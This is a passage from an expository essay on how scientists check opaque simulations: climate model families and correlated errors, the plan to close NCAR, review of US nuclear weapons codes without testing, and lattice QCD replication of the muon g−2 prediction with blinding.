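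In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023), Kuma used the published literature to trace the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and grouped them into 12 main families. Kuma concentrated on atmospheric physics because researchers think it contributes most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity, especially through the way models describe clouds (Stanley, *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, 2023). Kuma then compared the families' climate sensitivity, feedbacks and simulated temperatures, and found that related models were often similar.

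A short calculation shows how much evidence is lost when models share their errors. Suppose that each of N models makes an error of typical size σ, with no tendency to be too high or too low. Suppose also that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of the models then has an expected squared error of

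σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Each of the N models contributes σ² to the total, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ², and taking the average divides the total by N². If the models were independent, ρ would be 0 and the expression would shrink to σ²/N. The number of independent models that would do equally well is therefore

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n models have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the *effective number of models* is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 30 models with ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 30 are worth about 3 independent models. If each model is typically off by 1 °C, the average of 30 independent models would be off by about 0.2 °C, but the average of these 30 would be off by nearly 0.6 °C. Adding models hardly helps, since a hundred would be worth 3.26 and no number of them would be worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.33. Discarding 18 of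 the 30 would only reduce the effective number from 3.1 to 2.8. The formula applies to any panel whose members make correlated errors, including a panel of language models.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can yet measure how far models share errors about the climate of 2100, because that climate is still unknown, and real models cluster in families, some more closely related than others. Researchers therefore look for signs of kinship. Kuma used the history of the code, while Merrifield and colleagues looked for "fingerprints" in the long-term climate that each model simulates. However, two models' output may look alike because both are right. Early versions of the method that Merrifield and colleagues refined judged a model's quality and its independence on the same variables. The worry was that, as models improved, the method would treat their agreement as copying and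 mark them down. Its developers now use separate variables for the two judgments.

Merrifield and colleagues then gave each family equal weight. In CMIP6 this lowered both the median and the 75th percentile of climate sensitivity by 0.43 °C, bringing the distribution closer to that of CMIP5. So part of the apparent rise in sensitivity between the two rounds came from counting related high-sensitivity models several times. Kuma's weighting by code and family also partly reconciles the two rounds. Code history and simulated output are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement here gives the result some added support.

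Giving each model family one vote removes repetition, but the ensemble still contains only the kinds of model that have been built. Jebeile and Crucifix point out that each centre submits something like its best guess, so an ensemble covers unlikely but plausible outcomes poorly. The centres may also all leave out the same process or misrepresent it in the same way.

### Tracing errors through old code

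Inherited code can also make it hard to find out why a model goes wrong. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that the complexity and history of climate models put such explanations largely out of reach. According to O'Loughlin, who disagrees with them, they reason that the modules of a climate model affect one another throughout a run, so nobody can tell how much each module, such as clouds or sea ice, contributes to the model's overall behaviour. They also argue that modellers add *kludges*, inelegant fixes that make the current version work and that people may not fully understand. Later code depends on these fixes, which limits what anyone can change. Lenhard and Winsberg call this *generative entrenchment*, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

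The moisture program from the first section shows how this could happen. Its modeller hid an error in the transport scheme by raising the cloud threshold from 8 grams to 8.25. Years later, a successor who doesn't know this repairs the transport scheme. A box that correctly holds 8.2 grams should now be slightly cloudy, but the program gives clear sky. The repair seems to have made the clouds worse, and the successor may well undo it.

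Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that climate scientists lack *analytic understanding* of their models, meaning they cannot say how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures. They cite the intercomparisons as evidence. AMIP's organisers had hoped to trace strengths and weaknesses to particular parts of the models, but their 1998 review left some errors unexplained, and by CMIP3 this aim had almost vanished from the plans.

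O'Loughlin replies with cases in which scientists did trace errors. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry under 15 of the AMIP atmosphere models. In some models the heat wrongly flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere. The team suspected the clouds, partly because earlier comparisons had found large disagreements over them. When they repeated the calculation using observations to correct the cloud effects, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way.

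Pitari and colleagues compared four models of a scheme to cool the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. One model gave different results for ozone, which they traced to its leaving out chemical reactions on the surface of the resulting particles. Sengupta and Boyle studied four AMIP models that had started from the same code. Three of them shared a scheme for convective clouds, which form when moist air rises, but those three did not make similar errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

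These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever find the source of an error, though Lenhard and Winsberg had already conceded that scientists tracked some errors down. But scientists did not reach a complete understanding in these cases. Gleckler's team found fault with the treatment of clouds in general and did not examine the 15 models individually. Sengupta and Boyle's result is also a reason not to guess a model's faults from its ancestry alone.

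O'Loughlin suspects that the organisation of intercomparisons explains the difficulty at least as well as the code does. The models in AMIP differed in many ways at once, contrary to Schneider's law, and knowledge of how each group had tuned its model mostly stayed at that group's centre. Pitari's team could go further because it compared only four models and described each in detail. O'Loughlin proposes that modellers keep a shared *error repertoire*, a list of past errors, their sources and how they were detected. Before looking at the output, modellers would also write down which errors they expect. His explanation seems more useful than one based on the code, since scientists can share what they know more easily than they can untangle millions of lines of code. But if he is right, the justification for trusting a model depends on keeping the people who know it well.

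### The plan to break up NCAR

On 16 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle NCAR. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country", according to Live Science's *Forced closure of premier US weather-modeling institute could endanger millions of Americans*. In January the NSF asked for ideas on redistributing the centre's work. It supported the centre's weather programmes but did not say that climate research would continue, as Freedman noted in *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research* (2026). In February the NSF said that it would hand NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming to another operator.

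The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), the consortium that runs NCAR, sued in March 2026, and on 1 June a federal judge, R. Brooke Jackson, issued a preliminary injunction. The order is temporary, and Colorado Politics' *Judge blocks federal retaliation against Boulder climate agency* (2026) indicates that it stops only the transfer of the supercomputing centre. That is narrower than the headline of CBS News' *Judge blocks dismantling of Colorado's National Center for Atmospheric Research* suggests. The threat evidently remained, because on 20 August an environmental group sued to block the closure of the whole institute, as SEJ's *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (2026) records.

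The dispute has little to do with the quality of the models. Pampuro's *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab* reports that Jackson found no evidence that the NSF had ever expressed dissatisfaction with UCAR's management of the computing centre. In its suit, UCAR calls NCAR collateral damage in a campaign against Colorado, whose governor had refused to release a jailed former election official. Pampuro adds that internal government messages suggested another motive, opposition to UCAR's support for diversity initiatives and climate policies. Either way, a modelling centre that gets most of its money from one government can lose that money for reasons that no intercomparison would reveal. Eos' *What Americans Lose If Their National Center for Atmospheric Research Is Dismantled* notes that Congress had rejected the administration's proposed cuts to the NSF, but that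 its spending bill did not explicitly protect NCAR as a single institution.

If NCAR closed, its published code and the CMIP output stored on several continents would survive, and other centres could keep running CESM. The people who can do 300 runs and work out that the clouds are responsible would be much harder to replace. UCAR has already reported losing several specialists, including eight computing laboratory staff who worked at the Wyoming centre, since the government announced its plans for the supercomputer.

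## Nuclear weapons codes: checking simulations in secret and without tests

The US government classifies the programs that simulate its nuclear warheads, along with the warheads' designs and much of the data behind them, whereas anyone can download NCAR's climate model. As a result, most of the people who can check the warhead programs work for the laboratories that wrote them. Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia engineers the rest. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Department of Energy. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), written by a committee of outside experts who visited the laboratories, describes how the laboratories check one another's work.

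### What replaced the explosions

*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the United States exploded about one warhead a week in the Nevada desert at the height of the Cold War. It compares the tests to final exams for both the designers and the warheads. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on testing.

President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium on nuclear tests and asked how else the country could stay confident in its weapons. Victor Reis, then an assistant secretary of energy, worked out an answer with a small team from the three laboratories. Scientists would learn enough about nuclear explosions to find, explain and correct any fault that appeared as the warheads aged, and they would base their confidence on simulations validated by experiment. The programme became known as *stockpile stewardship*.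 The team expected it to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as testing had. The planners also wanted computers 10,000 times as fast as the best of 1993 within ten years, partly because the remaining experts on underground tests would soon retire.

Many people doubted the programme would work. In 1999, when the Senate debated a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had all held senior national security posts, wrote that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term. The Senate did not ratify the treaty. Reis and colleagues concede that the doubts were arguably justified then but believe the laboratories' later work has resolved them, though Reis is not a neutral judge because he helped design the programme.

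### Small experiments and old explosions

Los Alamos has published an example of how it validates a code without using nuclear material. *Code Validation Experiments* (Fishbine, 2002) describes an experiment in which a shock wave hit a column of dense gas, about 6 millimetres across, as it flowed down through air. The column curled up and broke apart in less than a thousandth of a second. A fog of tiny droplets made the gas visible to cameras, so the experimenters could measure its density and speed and compare them with the output of RAGE, an unclassified code.

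At first the highest speeds in the simulation were about twice those in the experiment. The two sides took about two years to get them to agree within 10 to 15 per cent, and much of the problem was in the measurements and in how the team compared them with the code. Cindy Zoldi, who ran the simulations, got a better match by giving the column a blurrier edge than the first measurements had shown. That adjustment alone would have made the match worthless as evidence, but the experimenters then measured the edge again and found that it was blurrier. Even so, the code did not reproduce the small ripples that later mix the gases.

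The pressures and temperatures in that experiment were far below those in a warhead. In *hydrodynamic* experiments, scientists use explosives to squeeze substitute materials until they flow like liquids. In *subcritical* experiments they squeeze plutonium itself, but in a way that can't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Neither kind produces a nuclear explosion, so for data on complete explosions the laboratories depend on records of more than a thousand past tests, which ended in 1992. Scientists have used modern codes to explain old results that nobody could explain at the time, according to *ASC Business Plan 2015* (Wade, 2015), a plan for the weapons computing programme.

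Before the laboratories rely on a simulation of a particular warhead, they adjust it until it reproduces that warhead's test history closely enough. They call this *baselining*. But programmers also used the test archive to develop the codes, so matching it is a weaker check, as matching the twentieth-century temperature record is for climate models. An earlier National Academies committee reported that the code developers acknowledged they could not yet make robust predictions for several key phenomena without calibrating the code to experiments on the problem at hand.

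The programme has had successes in studying ageing. When it began, many experts expected helium bubbles in old plutonium to merge into voids and weaken the metal fairly quickly. Researchers looked for this in plutonium from the stockpile and in samples made to age faster, but had not found it by 2016. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that the plutonium cores in most types of warhead would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues add that nobody yet had complete data on how old plutonium behaves under the conditions that explosives create in a weapon.

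### Rival laboratories with rival codes

The NNSA pays for two sets of weapons codes so that no judgment depends on a single approach. Los Alamos and Livermore each write their own, with different physical models and numerical methods. They have also used different equations of state for plutonium, which relate its pressure to its density and temperature. The laboratories tend to trust results that are similar despite these differences, and they try to explain any disagreements. They are in a stronger position than most others who check opaque models, because each laboratory can build the kind of model it is checking.

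Each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons work a year. About half involve only the laboratory's own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about a quarter bring in people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and the remaining quarter include someone from outside it, such as an academic, a military officer or a scientist from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The 2015 committee judged this system healthy, but found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance, except for major reviews, on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings.

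In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories tried a much more thorough review, called a *dual revalidation*, of the W76 submarine missile warhead. Livermore worked with Sandia's California branch, and Los Alamos worked with Sandia's main site in Albuquerque. Each team separately examined the warhead's design, test history and inspection records, and judged whether it could still meet its military requirements. The teams were not fully separate, because most of the specialists on Sandia's components came from Albuquerque on both sides. The laboratories did not repeat the exercise, and turned to smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

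One of the smaller reviews is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and the NNSA set up in 2008. It works as follows:

1. A director names the questions about safety, reliability or effectiveness that he wants answered for each warhead his laboratory looks after.
2. A team at the other laboratory builds its own model of the warhead and runs it on its own codes.
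3. The team reports directly to the director who asked, and not to the designers whose work it has examined.
4. The designers respond, and the director uses both the assessment and the response in writing his annual letter on the state of the stockpile.

According to the National Academies, a constructive exchange is more likely because the review decides no funding and has no winner. The director can also decide how much weight to give the criticism. AI companies have tested one another's models too, but in a weapons review the director gets a second model of the same weapon, made by people who have spent their careers working on them.

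Since 2003 the law has also required *red teams*, with members from all three laboratories, to challenge the assumptions behind each annual assessment. They too report to the laboratory director. Retired designers and officers carry out another yearly review for US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, and its commander writes a separate letter. In 2025 three independent teams questioned Sandia's assessment before its director signed, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

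The reviews find mistakes. A reviewer from the British establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, spotted a mathematical error in a Sandia safety system that several in-house reviews had missed, and the Air Force made changes. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered until someone who had worked on nuclear fuel but not on weapons suggested a method that both adopted. In both cases the useful critic came from outside the specialty, as Longino's account of criticism would predict. Secrecy makes such critics scarce because the laboratories have to clear and invite each one.

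The committee heard of cases in which reviewers recommended a fix and the Air Force or Navy did not make it, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In another case, the production team did not fully deal with a worn component because the review's findings were not solid enough to persuade it.

The two laboratories are less independent than their separate codes suggest. The same agency funds both, staff move between them, and officials have encouraged them to share codes and methods. Both also calibrate their codes against the same past nuclear tests. By the formula for the effective number of models, two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as only 1.25 independent ones. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real correlation, and it may be hard for the laboratories themselves to estimate. Cooperation has also helped them. By comparing their equations of state closely,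 they settled some long-standing differences about plutonium and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. But once they agree on a point, comparing their results can no longer show that both are wrong about it.

People without a security clearance can check very little of this. They can use some of the laboratories' unclassified programs, including MCNP, a radiation code with more than 10,000 users worldwide, and they can read published work on fusion. But when the earlier National Academies committee was concerned about the simulation of how materials mix, it put the details in a classified annex. Outsiders have to trust that the committee was competent and that somebody acted on its concern.

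### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories condense much of their evidence into a ratio, using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each important step in a weapon's operation, analysts choose a quantity that has to stay above a threshold. The margin, M, is the gap between the best estimate of the quantity and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, covers the possible error in both the estimate and the threshold. If M/U is well above 1, the quantity should clear the threshold even if both are off by as much as the analysts think possible.

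Suppose, as an invented example, that a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the simulation gives 130, so M is 30. Suppose also that the result could be off by 5 units because of doubtful input values, by 12 because another reasonable physical model would give a different answer, and by 9 because of the grid and numerical method. The ratio depends heavily on how the analyst treats these three errors.

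| How the analyst calculates U | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the input values | 5 | 6.0 |
| Combines all three as unrelated errors (the square root of 25 + 144 + 81) | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| Adds all three, in case they all go the same way | 26 | 1.2 |

Every row has the same part and simulation, but a reader who saw only the last column might be relaxed about the first result and worried about the third.

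The top row resembles a mistake that the earlier National Academies committee warned about. Laboratory staff had tested how sensitive one code's simulation of an implosion was to input values, choice of model and numerical method. All three mattered, but the input values mattered least. The committee said that the original methods for quantifying uncertainty had emphasised input values and needed updating to deal with the choice of model. This is harder because an analyst can rerun a code with an input 5 per cent higher, but nobody has a list of all the models that might be true. Comparing the two laboratories' codes gives some idea of how much the choice of model contributes to U, although two models are a very small sample.

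The same committee heard about a code that became less accurate when the staff replaced an old equation of state with a more modern one. Either the new equation was faulty or the old one had been masking an error elsewhere, as the raised cloud threshold did in the moisture program. The staff re-examined the equation in light of very recent results, and the committee expected the code to improve. The committee regarded the episode as a good example of scientists changing their minds.

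JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government and can see classified work, reviewed the method in 2005. It thought the approach promising but found that the laboratories did not yet define or apply it in the same way. The meaning of the ratio depends on the definition of U. If U is the largest possible error, a ratio of 2 means that the part can't fail. If U is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped spread of errors, the same ratio means about a 2 per cent chance of falling short.

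U does not include effects that nobody has thought of, and these can be large. When planners designed the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that compresses small capsules of fuel to make them fuse, the best codes suggested that a capsule would ignite. None did until December 2022. Reis and colleagues explain that uneven laser light and small flaws in the capsule distorted the implosions far more than researchers had at first appreciated. Even a plastic support membrane 110 nanometres thick had a substantial effect. This was a rare public occasion on which the laboratories had to predict something new in physics closely related to that of warheads, and the prediction was too optimistic. The comparison is imperfect, because a fusion capsule differs from a warhead and researchers can use old tests to correct the warhead codes.

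### Judgment and the people who have it

Since so much depends on what analysts think to include, it matters who they are and how they learned. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn from practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. Designers told them that the codes were only approximate and that knowing when to believe them took judgment developed over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that, in past weapons programmes, countries with information about existing weapons still had to work out a great deal for themselves. The sociologists concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world could in an important sense uninvent nuclear weapons.

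Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore, saw nuclear testing as a rite of passage. Young scientists became full designers by taking a device through to its test, and a successful test gave them and their colleagues a feeling of mastery. If the tests produced confidence partly as a ritual, then some of the testing era's confidence was never justified by the data, and losing it would not make the warheads less reliable. But the tests also showed designers when they were wrong, and designers who have worked only with simulations learn of their mistakes less often and less clearly.

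Hardly anyone who has designed and tested nuclear weapons can still be working at the laboratories. In 2015 the National Academies committee expected the number of such staff to reach zero "in the next decade or so". Someone who was 30 at the time of the last test is now about 64. Since 1992 the laboratories have also held no full design competition, which would run from a new idea to a working prototype without a nuclear test. The committee found that peer review, by contrast, was healthy, and recommended that designers compete to build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. The lack of competitions matters for the codes because people who no longer design weapons may become worse at judging simulations of them.

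The laboratories came closest in a study of a proposed *Reliable Replacement Warhead*. Los Alamos and Livermore each produced an inventive design, then criticised the other's at a large meeting in front of NNSA and Defense Department officials. The criticism improved both designs but left resentments that the committee still noticed years later. Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The committee wanted rivals to be able to answer technical criticism among themselves before officials saw the results.

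Some knowledge stays in people's heads only because nobody has written it down. A typical Livermore weapons code has up to a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. The earlier committee found that neither Livermore nor Los Alamos had systematic documentation of the physics, algorithms and design of its codes, and that both relied on the developers to remember. The developers said the codes changed too often for documentation to be practical. Meanwhile, the team behind each Livermore code had shrunk from about 25 full-time staff to about 17. Sandia documented its software better, so the lack of documentation at the other two labs was at least partly a choice. In July 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that the NNSA had collected estimates of what its scientific workforce would need over the next 20 years but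 had not fully assessed them. The NNSA has since outlined steps to do so.

### The dispute over new tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" (quoted in Deep Cuts, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2026). Almost a year later, the US government has not made clear whether this means nuclear explosions (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was not a nuclear test. According to NNSA (2026), its purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions.

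The officials responsible for the warheads have not asked for tests. The arsenal received its annual certification only weeks before Trump's order, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. In March 2026 the nominee to lead US nuclear forces endorsed that certification, Navy Times reported in *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country did not need explosive tests, though he acknowledged the president could choose to hold them, Salem reported in *Wright* (2026).

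People who want to prepare for tests mostly point to Russia and China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate that the United States faces an "intolerable disadvantage" if those countries test and it does not, according to Mediafax's Romanian-language report *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*. Russia and China deny testing, and some independent analysts dispute the evidence. In August, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw also cited suspected Chinese tests, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026).

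So the call for tests is not a sign that the government has lost faith in its codes. Little more can be concluded from it, because the officials who express confidence mostly depend on assessments by the laboratories that wrote the codes, and the public can't see the margins. The laboratories can report a loss of confidence. When Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate, he promised that if his secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. No president has had to act on such a warning.

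New tests might also add less information than expected. Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, thinks that very small nuclear tests of the kind that American officials attribute to Russia and China would provide some extra information but are not needed, AFSA reports. A full test would check the codes more rigorously, but it would show whether a warhead worked on one occasion and often not why. The 2015 committee thought that a nuclear test would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers found. Other countries could gain more from testing. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that Russia has carried out fewer tests than the United States, and China far fewer. Russia has said that it will test if the United States does, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. If the moratorium ended, the American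 laboratories could lose part of the advantage that their archive of old tests gives them.

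## The muon calculation: replication when only a few groups can do the work

As with nuclear weapons codes, only a few groups can build the simulations physicists need to predict one property of the muon, a short-lived, heavier relative of the electron. The simulations supply the most uncertain part of the prediction. Unlike the weapons laboratories, these groups publish their methods and results, and they have made some effort to avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

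### What the supercomputers work out

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet that wobbles in a magnetic field, and a number called g sets the magnet's strength. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it slightly. Physicists study half the excess, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. Every kind of particle contributes to it, so a gap between the measured value and the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, could reveal an undiscovered particle.

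Values of a below are in hundred-billionths (10⁻¹¹). *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) puts the contribution from electromagnetism at 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2. Physicists calculate it as a series of ever smaller corrections. That method fails for the strong force, which binds quarks together, because its corrections do not shrink at low energies. The largest strong-force term, *hadronic vacuum polarisation*, arises when a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks. It makes up about 0.006 per cent of the total but accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty.

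Physicists can infer this term from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, because those collisions also produce a photon that can turn into quarks. An exact formula converts the rate at which they produce particles made of quarks into the muon term. The alternative is *lattice QCD*, a simulation of the strong force from its basic equations:

1. The programmers replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid.
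2. The computer generates thousands of random snapshots of the strong-force field, choosing each with the probability that the theory gives it.
3. On each snapshot it calculates C(t), which measures how strongly the quarks' electric current at one moment is linked to the current a time t later.
4. It averages C(t) over the snapshots and adds up the contributions from all times, a = α² ∫ K(t) C(t) dt. Here α is the strength of electromagnetism and K(t) is a known weight.
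5. The group repeats the work on grids of different spacing and extrapolates to a spacing of zero, much as a modeller would refine the boxes of the moisture program.

Most of the computation comes from the grid. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 16, and the box must also be large enough not to squeeze the particles inside it. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) uses seven grids. The finest has about 400 million points, and the group generated some 5,000 snapshots on it. The group, which includes the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration, thanks the operators of thirteen supercomputers in five countries. It sets the quark masses and the scale of the grid from other measured properties of particles, so it has nothing to tune to the muon itself.

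### A prediction that moved

About twenty years ago, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment and got a value more than three standard deviations above the prediction. In 2017 theorists and experimenters formed the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative to agree on a single prediction. Their first review, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020), took the strong-force term from collision data. The average of the simulations of this term available then was 7,116 ± 184, too imprecise to decide anything.

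In April 2021 a new experiment at Fermilab confirmed Brookhaven's result, and their combined result was 4.2 standard deviations above the prediction. That same month BMW published a simulation comparable in precision to the collision data, and its result was much closer to the measurement.

| Result | Strong-force term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 consensus, from collision data | 6,931 ± 40 | 116,591,810 ± 43 |
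| BMW simulation, published 2021 | 7,075 ± 55 | about 116,591,954 |
| 2025 consensus, from simulations | 7,132 ± 61 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Measured world average, 2025 | – | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |

BMW's strong-force term differed from the consensus by 144, or about two standard deviations when their errors are combined. One group's simulation was not enough to overturn decades of collision data, and it was reasonable in 2021 to wait for results from other groups.

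Then CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, measured how often collisions produce a pair of pions and got a significantly higher rate than earlier experiments had. The experiments now disagreed by far more than their stated errors, and Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any of them. Their 2025 review, the Theory Initiative's second, therefore gives no average of the collision data and uses an average of simulations instead. The change raised the strong-force term by 201, five times the error stated in the first review.

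The new prediction appeared on 28 May 2025. Six days later the Fermilab team announced its final result, described in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025). The measurement exceeded the new prediction by 38 ± 63, so the two did not conflict. It exceeded the 2020 prediction by 262, nearly six standard deviations. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five, so without the simulations they might well have announced a new particle.

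The agreement is less precise than it sounds, because the prediction is still about four times as uncertain as the measurement. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, say the theory's precision must improve by that factor to make full use of the experiment. An unknown particle that added 50 units could still go undetected within the prediction's uncertainty.

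### How the groups kept their errors apart

Few groups could attempt the whole calculation at BMW's precision, but many could do part of it. In 2018 the RBC/UKQCD collaboration had proposed splitting the sum over t into three *windows*. Grid errors affect short times, while statistical noise and the size of the box affect long times. All three affect the middle window much less, and it makes up about a third of the total. Physicists can also calculate this window from collision data, so they could compare the simulations with experiments as well as with one another.

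The groups also represent quarks on the grid in different ways, called *discretisations*. Each distorts the physics differently at a finite spacing, and all the distortions should vanish as the spacing goes to zero. If groups with different discretisations agree after extrapolating to zero spacing, grid error is unlikely to explain their agreement. The table gives the contribution of the two lightest quarks, which is the largest part of the middle window.

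| Group and year | Discretisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2020 | staggered, with "stout" smoothing | 2,073 ± 14 |
| Mainz, 2022 | Wilson | 2,070 ± 14 |
| ETM, 2022 | twisted-mass Wilson | 2,065 ± 13 |
| χQCD, 2022 | overlap, on other groups' snapshots | 2,067 ± 18 |
| RBC/UKQCD, 2023 | domain-wall | 2,064 ± 6 |
| Fermilab/HPQCD/MILC, 2024 | another staggered form | 2,074 ± 4 |

The results agree to within half a per cent. For the whole middle window, Aliberti and colleagues give 2,366 ± 4. In 2022 Gilberto Colangelo and colleagues had calculated about 2,294 ± 14 from the older collision data, nearly five standard deviations lower. Comparing this window, a third of the calculation, therefore showed the disagreement much more clearly than comparing the whole had in 2021.

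Groups can also come to agree because they know one another's answers. RBC/UKQCD's first figure for this quantity, in 2018, was 2,029 ± 14, and its 2023 figure is much closer to the other groups'. A better calculation would explain the change, but so would looking for mistakes until the answer matched. *Blinding* guards against the second possibility. Before analysing their 2024 data, BMW and its partners multiplied the data by random numbers that the analysts did not know. If the true value is 2,070 and the secret factor is 1.03, the analysts see 2,132 and cannot tell whether their result agrees with any other group's. BMW and its partners removed the factors only when the analysis was final and the manuscript almost complete. All three calculations that Aliberti and colleagues discuss for the largest part of the long-time window were also blind.

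The Fermilab experimenters did something similar with hardware, timing the muons' wobble against a clock whose exact rate they did not know. According to the acknowledgements of *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), two people outside the team, Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, set the clock and monitored it.

The groups are not completely independent. In averaging the middle-window results, Aliberti and colleagues assume that groups sharing snapshots have identical statistical errors, and that groups using the same discretisation for the quarks they measure have identical systematic errors. In terms of the effective number of models, this sets the correlation for the shared part to 1, so repeating that part adds no weight. For the whole strong-force term, only BMW, Mainz and RBC/UKQCD have reached the highest precision. One small electromagnetic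 correction comes from BMW alone, so nobody has replicated it.

*Revisiting the Muon Anomaly from e⁺e⁻ → Hadrons* (2025) objects that the simulation results still vary too much to be conclusive. The objection has some merit, since two groups differ by more than 2.5 standard deviations on the charm quark's contribution to the middle window. But that contribution is about 1 per cent of the window, and the objection is much weaker against the light-quark results in the table.

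BMW's 2024 calculation is no longer a pure check on the collision data, because it uses some of them. BMW made it with DMZ, a group of specialists in such data. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) takes the noisiest stretch, at very long times, from collision experiments, which agree with one another there. That stretch supplies less than 5 per cent of the term. The new prediction is more precise and lies within half a standard deviation of the measurement. Aliberti and colleagues left the 2024 figures out of their window averages because a journal had not yet published them, and used BMW's older ones.

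### The experimenters' regress

Judging whether a replication was competent seems to require already knowing the right answer. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem, which he called the *experimenters' regress*, in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. He had studied the dispute over Joseph Weber, an American physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with heavy metal bars. Other laboratories built bars and found nothing. To know whether their bars worked, physicists had to know whether a working bar ought to detect anything, and they disagreed about that.

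Experimenters can calibrate a bar by sending an electrostatic pulse of known size into it and checking whether the pulse registers. Collins argues that this did not have to end the dispute, because Weber could have denied that such a pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave does. Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, replied that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Collins answers that he never called Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. On that reading, their views are fairly close. Weber could have held out without contradicting himself, but he would have had to keep finding new excuses.

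The muon simulators mostly avoided the regress. At very short times the ordinary series of corrections works even for the strong force, and BMW's simulation agrees with it. BMW also set the scale of its grid using two different measured quantities and got consistent results. Blinding helped most. A group had to declare its analysis finished before it knew whether it agreed with anyone, so until then nobody could judge its competence by its answer.

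The collision experiments still disagree with each other. If physicists accepted CMD-3 and discarded the others because CMD-3 comes closer to the simulations, the experiments could no longer support the simulations. One possible explanation for the disagreement was a fault in Phokhara, a program that three of the experiments use to model extra photons, since such a fault could have affected all three. Follow-up studies suggest that Phokhara is most likely not the cause. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (July 2026) still left open whether something strange had happened in the old experiments.

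### The W boson and a machine that no longer runs

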